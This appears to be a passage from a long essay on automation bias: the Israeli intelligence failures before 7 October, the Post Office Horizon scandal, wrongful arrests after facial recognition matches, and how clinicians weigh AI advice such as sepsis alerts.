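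Hamas seems to have tested the fence in the weeks before the attack. The Jerusalem Post reports that it tried out motorcycles, small bridges and explosives, and blew up an important beam a week before the attack without provoking a response. The defence ministry says that the sensors did provide early warning, and that the military's requirements for the fence had never included stopping a mass breach made with explosives.

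### What people reported

Officers had several other sources of evidence before the final night, and found a reason to set most of them aside.

| Evidence | Source | Why officers set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| The "Jericho Wall" invasion plan | A captured Hamas document | They thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities |
| Drills, mapping and digging near the fence | Lookouts watching camera feeds | They thought Hamas was putting on a show, or that the people were farmers |
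| Drills that matched the plan | A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications | They called the scenario imaginary |
| An attack in the week after Yom Kippur | An informant of Shin Bet, the domestic security service | They expected more intelligence if the attack was real |

The 40-page Jericho Wall plan called for an attack on a Sabbath or religious holiday, with drones knocking out cameras and communications before fighters stormed villages and bases. The 7 October attack followed the plan closely. Hanauer and Connell say that Israel had the document more than a year beforehand, while N12 reported that military intelligence had received a detailed version in 2018. In July 2022, the intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division told senior officers that such an invasion was the gravest threat their forces faced.

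Analysts could see from the plan what preparations to look for, but according to Hanauer and Connell, nobody ordered them to look. That was a worse mistake than initially doubting the plan. The doubt had some basis, since armed groups write plans that they can't carry out, but looking for the preparations would have taken little effort and could have shown whether the doubt was justified.

The lookouts, mostly young women doing compulsory service, saw fighters in the uniforms of Hamas's best unit practising attacks on models of villages, observation posts and a tank. They also saw people in civilian clothes approach the fence with maps, study the ground and dig holes. This happened once or twice a week, then daily, and eventually almost constantly. A senior commander threatened one lookout with a court martial if she kept talking about such "nonsense". On 7 October, Hamas killed 15 lookouts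 and kidnapped seven.

These women were interpreting feeds from cameras and sensors, so this was not simply a dispute between people and machines. They would have seen much less without the cameras, but the army needed them to notice that the people filmed walking near the fence were coming more often each month. An officer who trusted the equipment therefore had a reason to listen to the people who watched its output all day.

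The sergeant's evidence came from intercepted communications. In July 2023 she reported that several elite Hamas battalions were training twice a week to seize villages across the border, and wrote, "This is a plan designed to start a war." Several colleagues agreed. A senior officer replied that the scenario was imaginary and that analysts needed to separate posing from what was realistic. Shortly before the attack she emailed another warning that Hamas's forces had practised the plan and would know how to carry it out when the order came.

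Together, the cameras and the intercepts made it almost certain that the drills were happening, and hardly anyone seems to have disputed that. The argument was about why Hamas was drilling, since a group that wanted to look dangerous might drill in much the same way as one that was about to attack. More reports of drills could therefore add little unless they showed a change. The lookouts and the sergeant did report changes in how often the drills took place and how closely they matched the plan, and this part of their evidence deserved the most weight.

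Hamas also encouraged demonstrations at the border so that crowds there would seem routine. Officers could grow used to reports of crowds, as nurses grow used to false alarms.

### Waiting for more intelligence

The Shin Bet informant's report covered intentions and timing, which made it more useful than another account of a drill. Shin Bet considered the source credible, but its managers reasoned that "if this really nears implementation, we'll receive additional intelligence" and did not pass the report up.

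Like the officer at the guard post with a silent sensor, Israeli officials treated the lack of further warnings as evidence that no attack was coming, although their other sources could easily have missed a real one. Hamas sent orders by courier, used wired telephones and told only a few leaders about the plan. Israel had also cut back much of the intelligence collection that might have supplied those warnings.

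The week the informant had named passed without an attack. Officers who knew of the report could have taken this as a sign that the source was wrong, although the source could have been right about the attack and wrong about the date by a few days. Something similar may have happened in the spring. According to some press reports, Hamas planned to attack on the eve of Passover but called it off after noticing a change in the deployment of Israeli forces. The army reportedly concluded that its warning had been a false alarm, but if the reports are right, Hamas called off the attack because the army had acted on the warning.

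Military intelligence has a small "devil's advocate" unit to challenge accepted views. Its head also warned senior officials in writing on 21 and 26 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and told the head of military intelligence the same thing on 27 September, but they did not change their assessment.

### The night before the attack

About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would give their phones a more reliable connection inside Israel. Officers took this technical signal seriously enough to wake Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, at 3:30 a.m. But Hamas had activated such cards during earlier exercises, so the officers concluded that this was probably another exercise and decided to return to the matter later, without changing the army's posture at the border.

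The earlier activations were a fair reason to doubt that an attack was coming, but they could not rule one out, because a good rehearsal looks the same as preparation for a real attack.

The officers had other signs that night. Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, report findings from a military investigation that Israel's censors cleared for publication in November. The investigation lists five indicators:

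- Hamas members activated dozens of SIM cards.
- Rocket units made unusual movements.
- Anti-tank forces changed their deployment.
- Senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously.
- There was movement near a bunker belonging to Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military chief, whom Israeli intelligence detected entering an underground emergency shelter.

Officials considered each indicator separately and found a reason to discount it. Suppose Hamas holds 1,000 exercises for every attack, and each of the five signs is three times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. Any one sign raises the chance of an attack only from 0.1% to 0.3%, so an officer could reasonably explain it away. If the signs are independent, all five together raise the chance to about 20%.

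But the signs were probably not independent. A large exercise might involve the rocket units, the anti-tank units and the senior commanders at once, in which case the five signs together would be much weaker evidence than 20% suggests. The published findings do not establish whether all five signs, especially Deif's move to the shelter, had ever appeared together before an exercise. If they had done so several times, the officers' conclusion was easier to defend, but if the combination was new, explaining the signs separately was a serious error.

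Even a small chance of an attack could have justified some precautions. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, said later that one hour's warning would have let him get his soldiers outside and equipped, block the approach roads and alert the security squads in the villages. The retired general Gershon Hacohen disagrees. He says in an interview, *The Problem Was Not in the Intelligence* (Cohen, 2026), that only two posts around Gaza were ready to fight, and that warnings achieve nothing when people misunderstand the threat. But a village squad that has collected its weapons can save lives without understanding the enemy's whole plan, even if Hacohen is right that an hour would not have saved the border.

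### Fewer people listening

When the SIM cards came on before the attack, which began early on a Saturday morning, the army's head of operations asked Unit 8200 for more intelligence. In 2021, according to Hanauer and Connell, officials had cut the number of people in the unit who worked on Gaza and paused collection there at night and on weekends.

Israel had lost other sources too:

- Unit 8200 had stopped intercepting Hamas's handheld radios because it thought this was a waste of effort. The attackers used such radios to coordinate the assault.
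- The army closed Hatzav, its unit for monitoring Arabic-language social media and other public sources, in December 2021.
- Shin Bet found it harder to recruit informants after Israel withdrew its settlers from Gaza in 2005 and Hamas took control in 2007.
- After the rocket war of 2021, intelligence officials concentrated on rockets. This left three people in the Gaza Division to study Hamas's ground forces.

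Not all of these losses are cases of machines replacing people. Radio interception is itself a technical method, and officials moved many of the unit's staff to other targets, such as Iran. As for informants, Hanauer and Connell write that Israel first lost access to people in Gaza and then came to rely more on technology.

Roni Numa, a retired general leading the army's investigation into how it handled the Jericho Wall plan, makes a more direct accusation of overreliance. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports his shock that "very serious people" in the units thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture. A transcript can be accurate and still lose a speaker's tone or the significance of an odd phrase. But these were brief remarks at a public event, and Numa did not say how many specialists the army had replaced or identify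 a message that the software had caused it to miss. A lack of expertise also can't explain why the sergeant's superiors didn't believe her reports, since she understood the intercepts well.

The army's reduced presence at the border fits the overreliance explanation better. Carchidi writes that the army believed the sensors, cameras and remote-controlled guns allowed it to post fewer people there, but also that it may simply have needed the troops elsewhere. On 7 October it had three battalions on the Gaza border and 35 in the West Bank, where violence between Palestinians and Israeli settlers had increased. Two days earlier it had moved two commando companies from Gaza to the West Bank.

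### Overreliance and its rivals

The reported reasons for dismissing the warnings do not fit the explanation that officers trusted the barrier. Officers mostly argued that Hamas was unable or unwilling to attack, rather than citing the barrier's quiet sensors. The Shin Bet managers did rely on silence, but from intelligence sources in general rather than from the fence. If trust in the barrier were the reason, we would also expect officers to have believed technical signals more readily than human ones, but they explained away the sergeant's intercepts and the SIM cards as well as the lookouts' reports.

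A fixed belief about Hamas, which Israelis call the *conceptzia* ("the concept"), explains this pattern better. Leaders thought Hamas could not mount a large ground attack and would not risk the money and jobs that came with calm. Hanauer and Connell put this belief "first and foremost" among the causes and treat confidence in technology as a contributing factor. In late September, the commander of the Gaza Division asked for an analysis of border security. It showed that six Hamas battalions were drilling every week, but the division's intelligence officer stressed the economic benefits of calm and concluded that Hamas would keep the peace.

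This explanation is easy to overuse. After any surprise attack, we can say that the victims held a mistaken belief, but that does little to explain why they held it or whether the evidence should have changed their minds. Israel had some evidence for its belief. In May 2023, Hamas even gave it intelligence about another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, apparently to look like a partner. Halevi's order on the last night suggests that the belief was not completely fixed. He told military intelligence to review its information while doubting the assumption that Hamas did not want war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request of its kind from a senior leader about Gaza.

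The barrier may also have strengthened the belief. Part of the concept was that Hamas could not launch a large assault across such a heavily monitored border. An officer who thinks nobody can get through the fence will see fighters practising to breach it as putting on a show. Overreliance could therefore have lowered the officer's estimate of the danger long before any report arrived. The army's former chief engineering officer, who investigated the barrier's failure, compared it to the Maginot Line and said that long and expensive projects create "excessive confidence". This is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much of the belief came from the barrier and how much from Hamas's apparent restraint.

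Each of the other explanations covers part of the failure. Israel's leaders saw Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and the West Bank as more urgent, which explains the shortage of troops and analysts at Gaza but not why some officers rejected warnings they had received.

Hierarchy partly explains why some warnings did not reach senior leaders. The sergeant's warnings circulated by email and, according to Hanauer and Connell, did not get past mid-level officers. On 3 October, Unit 8200 briefed the head of military intelligence for 90 minutes without mentioning what its female analysts had reported about Gaza. But the head of the devil's advocate unit did reach senior leaders and failed to persuade them. A better channel for dissent would probably have helped, but it might only have delivered more warnings to people who held the same belief.

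Several surviving lookouts think their superiors ignored them because they were women. Hanauer and Connell agree that the army undervalued women's reports, and the threat of a court martial suggests contempt as well as disagreement. But officers also dismissed warnings from the male head of the devil's advocate unit. To measure the effect of the lookouts' sex, we would need to compare how officers responded to their reports and to similar reports from young men of the same rank, which may be impossible because the lookout units were almost entirely female.

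All these judgements depend on accounts from people who may want to shift the blame. The army's analysts have publicly complained that Unit 8200 gave too little weight to the SIM cards, and the unit has publicly replied that the analysts dismissed any sign of a threat from Hamas.

### The same mistake in 1973

Israel had also been surprised when Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. Military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had a stronger air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Agranat Commission later found that officers had ample warning but fitted the evidence to this belief. Israel created the devil's advocate unit as a result. A fixed belief produced a similar failure in 1973 without a smart fence, which weakens the case for blaming the fence in 2023. But Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, points out that Israeli leaders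 in 1973 were urgently discussing a possible war before it began, whereas in 2023 the attack itself came as a surprise. He quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, who says that many people in military intelligence warned of the danger in 1973 and its chief ignored them, while in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong.

### Inquiries and new complaints

More than three years after the attack, Israel still has no state commission of inquiry. Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister at the time of the attack, wanted politicians to appoint its members, while his opponents wanted an independent body to do so. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 a newly elected parliament gave preliminary approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill for an independent commission. The bill must pass three more readings. The commission would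 have five members and publish an interim report within a year of its creation. It could answer questions that the press cannot, such as how often the five indicators had appeared together before and how many earlier warnings about Gaza had been wrong.

Some lookouts say they are still afraid to raise warnings. In August 2026 the October Council, which represents hundreds of families affected by the attack, published testimony from lookouts, soldiers and former officials. According to The Jerusalem Post's *October Council*, soldiers feared commanders would see them as a "nuisance", and one soldier's mother said her daughter faced "threats and silencing" for reporting signs of danger. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) also reports that lookouts described Hamas members repeatedly crossing the ceasefire line inside Gaza to see how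 quickly the army would respond.

The council is campaigning for changes, and it collects anonymous accounts through a WhatsApp number, so its report can't show how common the problem is. The army could find out by following a sample of lookouts' reports to see who read each one, what they decided and whether they told the lookout why.

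## When a computer's output outweighs a person's testimony

An organisation can discount what people tell it even if none of its employees weighs evidence badly. Suppose an accounting system shows that a shop is £24,000 short. An auditor records the figure as a loss because the form has no other word for it. The shopkeeper is contractually liable for losses, and so now has to prove that no money was lost. The shopkeeper blames the software, but an investigator points out that a thief would do the same. The auditor and the investigator may both be following ordinary practice, but together they have turned an unchecked figure into an accusation and given the shopkeeper's word almost no weight.

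In the space-capsule experiment, only one student knowingly accepted a diagnosis that the readings contradicted. An organisation can accept a computer's output despite contrary evidence without anyone knowingly doing so, because the person who hears someone deny the output may not be the one who could check the denial.

### How Horizon created shortfalls

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who are self-employed and often run a branch inside their own shop, used it to record sales, payments and cash deliveries. Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have and showed a shortfall if the sub-postmaster counted less. The shortfall could be false even if the count was correct, because the amount Horizon calculated could be wrong.

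A fault that came to light at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how this happened. The screen froze when a sub-postmaster tried to confirm the arrival of £8,000 in cash from another branch. Pressing Enter again seemed to do nothing, but each time Horizon recorded another £8,000. The four recorded deliveries came to £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. To find the error, somebody had to compare this total with the sending branch's records, which would show that only £8,000 had moved.

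Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely. The Post Office denied this for years, which seemed to leave only the sub-postmaster and the branch's own staff to blame.

### What the Post Office did with complaints

Jo Hamilton ran a village Post Office branch in Hampshire. When Horizon showed a shortfall of about £2,000, Hamilton rang the helpline and followed its instructions, and the shortfall doubled. Many sub-postmasters later said the helpline had told them that nobody else was having such problems. This made each caller seem like an isolated case, although the Post Office could have counted the calls.

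Sub-postmasters had to sign off their accounts to keep trading. Some paid the shortfall from their own savings. Others entered figures that matched Horizon's, hoping the error would correct itself, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Hamilton entered matching figures, and the Post Office charged her with both false accounting and theft, although its investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, but would not accept a plea that blamed the computer.

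Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. In 2007 a High Court judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. Castleton, who had no lawyer at the trial, lost. The judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

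A denial after an accusation is weak evidence, since guilty and innocent people both deny things. Calling for help before any accusation is stronger evidence of innocence, because a thief has good reason not to draw attention to missing money. Suppose the Post Office thought theft was nine times as likely as a software fault when a branch showed a large shortfall, and that 60% of innocent sub-postmasters would ring the helpline repeatedly but only 5% of thieves would. Repeated calls would then reduce the chance of theft from 90% to 43%. These figures are invented, but anyone who dismissed Castleton's calls as self-serving ignored the fact that he made them before he was accused.

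### How the burden of proof moved

The Post Office brought most of the criminal cases itself, so the supposed victim was also the investigator and the prosecutor. The law on computer evidence helped it. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer-produced document as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly. If the defence can show that it may not have been, the prosecution must prove that it was.

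The Post Office had wanted this change. It told the Law Commission in 1995 that it would find prosecutions difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*.

In theory, a defendant has ample opportunity to challenge the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to rebut it is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster on trial for theft in 2010, sought that evidence. Days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers received a document about a bug that had affected dozens of branches but did not disclose it to the defence. The jury convicted Misra, who was eight weeks pregnant, and the judge sent her to prison on her son's tenth birthday.

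The failure to disclose such documents is also the best argument against blaming the presumption, because prosecutors already had a duty to hand over evidence that might help the defence. If the Post Office had done so, sub-postmasters could have rebutted the presumption, and many of the convictions might never have happened. Yet the presumption made that failure much more damaging, because it helped prosecutors win when they said nothing about faults. Under section 69, they could have lost such a case for lack of proof.

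The civil case *Bates v Post Office* finally exposed the faults in 2019. The judge, Peter Fraser, relied heavily on Fujitsu's own records of errors and found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating the shortfalls as real losses and leaving the accused to disprove them. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute.

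The public inquiry led by Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It said that about 1,000 people had been convicted and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened. It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

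That finding limits what we can learn about overreliance from Horizon. An investigator who had heard only that Horizon was reliable may have trusted it too much. Someone who knew about the bugs and kept quiet was protecting the Post Office by using other people's trust in computers, including that of judges and juries, and did not have automation bias themselves.

### The presumption in 2026

The presumption remains in force after the scandal. The government asked for evidence on it in January 2025 but had not published a response as of September 2026. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69. She argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she proposed a milder version, under which courts could admit computer evidence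 that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would have to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable.

Chakrabarti withdrew both proposals. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that the minister seemed determined to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. Such rules could make computer evidence easier to challenge, but Arbuthnot complained that the presumption would remain.

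Governments have objected that a stricter rule could cause long delays, because almost all criminal cases now use some computer evidence. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records Kidron's reply that evidence used so widely should not be "above the law". The objection has some force against section 69, which would now apply to every text message and email, but it is much weaker against the March version, because few defendants could reasonably dispute when a text message arrived. Courts in Germany and France also still try people under stricter rules. Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister saying that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before anyone relies on their output, and that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered.

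The Ministry of Justice has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs. The distinction is sensible, but the ministry puts breathalyser readouts in the second group. A breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor.

The Post Office is opposing a deceased sub-postmaster's appeal over Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that the Capture convictions are unsafe.

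### Arrests after a facial recognition match

Police who use facial recognition usually start with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. The software compares it with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Most American police forces that use it tell officers to treat the result as a lead, which means they need other evidence before they arrest anyone.

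The size of the database is one reason for this rule. Suppose one in a million unrelated people looks as much like the culprit as the software's best matches do. A search of 10 million people will then find about ten innocent lookalikes. Even if the culprit is in the database, a person picked at random from these 11 has only a 9% chance of being the culprit.

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a stolen car from a stranger in a car park. Image-matching software flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for the seller, according to *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026). That figure measures how similar two images are, though it can easily be mistaken for an 85% chance of guilt. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 86 days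 in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

In January 2025, The Washington Post published an investigation of arrests that followed facial recognition matches. Of the 23 police departments with detailed records that it examined, 15, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. The Post also identified eight people whom police had wrongly arrested. Officers could have ruled out most of them by checking an alibi, comparing tattoos or, in one case, following up DNA and fingerprints from the scene. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant.

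Officers often tried to confirm the match by showing it to a witness, but this check is much weaker than it seems. Suppose a witness picks the culprit from a set of photographs 60% of the time and picks a randomly chosen innocent suspect 5% of the time. Being picked would then raise the suspect's chance of guilt from 9% to 55%. But the software selected this suspect because of a resemblance to the culprit. If a witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the chance rises to only 13%. A likeness that an officer sees when comparing the two faces is weak evidence for the same reason.

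In New York in 2025, a victim identified Trevis Williams after a facial recognition search, and police arrested him. Williams was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described, and his phone's location data put him about 12 miles away. The victim's first description was better evidence than the later identification, because the software had not influenced it.

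Lancaster reports that by mid-2026 the American Civil Liberties Union had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests since 2019 that followed false facial recognition matches. Those arrested include Robert Dillon, whom police in Jacksonville Beach charged over an attempted child abduction although he lived and worked 300 miles away. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent about six months in jail after police in North Dakota suspected her of bank fraud. Bank records helped clear her. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports her claim that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating evidence.

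Some places have turned the advice to treat facial recognition matches only as leads into binding rules. Under a Maryland law that took effect in October 2024, a match cannot be the only basis for an arrest. In a settlement the same year, Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest people on a match alone or put a matched person in a photo line-up without other evidence. The line-up rule directly addresses the lookalike problem.

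A policy that nobody enforces may achieve little. According to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, allows officers to use facial recognition only for leads. Its officers arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit on 6 November 2026. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arresting someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective did not have automatic immunity at this stage. If other courts agree, officers who fail to corroborate a match before making an arrest could be sued personally.

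A proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses when no human expert presents it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) shows that the committee was still deciding in May whether to revise the rule, seek more comments or study it further. The rule would do little for people like Richardson, because it would govern what a court may hear at trial, and prosecutors dropped his case before trial.

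### A measured error rate in Michigan

The 15 known mistakes do not give an error rate for facial recognition, because nobody knows how many searches lead to correct arrests. Error rates are available for a different kind of system, MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used from October 2013 to August 2015 to accuse people of fraud, often without any employee reviewing the case. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire and could make a finding of fraud if they didn't answer within ten days, although many people never saw the questions. The agency could then demand the benefits back along with a penalty of four times the amount. In its first review, the state reversed 93% of 22,427 fully automated findings. A larger review put the error rate at 85% for automated findings and 44% for those in which an employee had played some part. The employees may have handled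 different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference, and 44% is still a very high error rate for fraud accusations.

### The gun alert that people had cancelled

On 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. An AI system that searches the school's camera feeds for guns flagged him. According to the BBC, reviewers at Omnilert, the company that makes the system, thought the image appeared to show a gun and passed it to the school district's safety team. That team found no weapon and cancelled the alert.

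The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him, but found no weapon.

People reviewed the alert twice, and the second review was correct. The principal had received the alert, but the news that it was false had not registered with her. When the officers set out, they were also responding to a report from a principal and a fellow officer, which probably sounded more reliable than an unconfirmed camera image. The district's superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do, by raising an alert for people to check. That describes the software fairly but leaves out the response. To prevent a repeat, the district could ensure that a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert, and that whoever calls the police says whether anybody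 has seen a gun.

### Mistaken witnesses and useful machines

None of this means an organisation should generally believe people over computers. In a 2020 review of studies of real police line-ups, the psychologist Gary Wells and colleagues found that witnesses who picked somebody chose a person the police knew to be innocent about 37% of the time. Eyewitness mistakes also contributed to most of the US wrongful convictions overturned through DNA testing, though those cases are not a random sample.

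Automated records have also cleared people whom other evidence had put at risk. Phone data supported Williams, bank records helped Lipps, and Fujitsu's error records helped the sub-postmasters. Facial recognition itself helped Andrew Conlyn, whom Florida prosecutors charged over a fatal car crash in 2017. Conlyn said he had been the passenger and a stranger had pulled him from the wreck. His lawyers used the software to identify the stranger from police video, the man confirmed the story, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The match worked well as a lead because the lawyers then had to find the man and ask him what he had seen.

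### Testing each kind of evidence

The test in section 69 was whether the computer was operating properly. That test was useful for Horizon, but facial recognition software that returns an innocent lookalike may be operating as its designers intended. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the British government's call for evidence, argues that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date for AI systems whose outputs are uncertain. A court needs to know how often the system is wrong in similar conditions, such as with a blurred image and a database of the same size. The accused also needs access to the system's error records, because the organisation that runs it may have a reason to hide them.

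Testimony needs different checks from a computer's output. Police should write down the witness's description before anyone runs a search, and an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect should conduct the line-up. A denial alone may tell them little, but it often contains something they can check, such as a place of work. Organisations should also count the complaints they receive about a system. One sub-postmaster who blames Horizon may be lying, but hundreds who independently describe similar faults are strong evidence that something is wrong with it.

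How much testing is worthwhile depends on what the organisation plans to do with the result. A 9% chance of guilt is a good reason to ask someone's employer whether they were at work, but it is nowhere near enough to jail them while they try to prove that themselves.

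## What changes when the warning comes from an AI model

People stop checking an AI model for much the same reasons they stop checking a ward monitor. The model is usually right, checking takes effort, and they have other work to do. Most alarms about rare events are still false unless the model's false alarm rate is extremely low. Doctors who are used to an AI may also look less carefully without it, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), an editorial for nurses, describes two scenes that could also happen with much older equipment. In one, a nurse dismisses the night's third sepsis alert by reflex. In the other, a less experienced nurse delays reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything".

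In a 2025 study on the effect of effort, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to review an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some only had to flag wrong suggestions, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, although sceptics may also differ in other ways, such as being more careful.

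Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* that older medical decision aids mostly applied fixed rules. An engineer could list the conditions that would set off an alert, which nobody can do for a model that has learned from millions of records. A modern model can also give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer, draw on the same records as the people it advises, and summarise what those people have written.

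### Advice that is right on one image and wrong on the next

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of leading AI systems "jagged" because the systems do well on some difficult tasks but fail on others that seem simpler, such as counting objects in an image. A system's good record on one kind of case may therefore be weak evidence of how it will do on another, and users often can't tell which kind they are looking at.

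In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an estimate from an AI of this sort on the screen. The researchers had trained the AI on one collection of breast cancer images but took the test images from three collections, one of them of bowel cancer. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

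One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. In 29 others, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. By this measure, the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, because many estimates moved closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line.

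The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. An expert who estimates 27% one week could easily estimate 23% for the same image two weeks later. The experiment didn't include a group that did both rounds without AI, which would have shown how many reversals to expect from this variation alone.

The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. They overturned 19 correct judgements with this limit and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure (28 percentage points instead of 19), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Across all the images, the experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own 0.55. They gave some weight to bad advice, though less than to good advice.

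The 7% includes assessments in which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often experts follow wrong advice. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI diagnosis to the patient's detriment in only 12 of 5,264 AI-supported readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so its errors misled pathologists about one time in ten. Much of the gap between 7% and 0.2% may come from a more accurate AI rather than more careful doctors.

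An earlier experiment, published in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, found a far larger effect. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust later ones, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Some of the gap could reflect harder images, because the study compared mammograms with right and wrong suggestions rather than radiologists with and without AI.

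A model can help by signalling when a case is unfamiliar. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a model that labels such cases "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk score. A doctor who sees this label knows not to treat the lack of an alarm as reassurance.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

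Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model to predict sepsis, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but caught only 33% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Staff who assumed that patients without an alert didn't have sepsis would have missed two-thirds of the cases.

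Epic had reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said the company's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Two other groups tested it while it ran without showing alerts to staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did so at Tufts Medicine, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did so at Mass General Brigham, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis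 Definitions*.

| Version and place | Patients flagged | Hit rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, published 2021 | 18% | 33% | 12% |
| Version 2, four health systems | about 5% to 19% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13% to 26% |
| Version 2, Tufts Medicine | about 14% | 62% | 14.5% |
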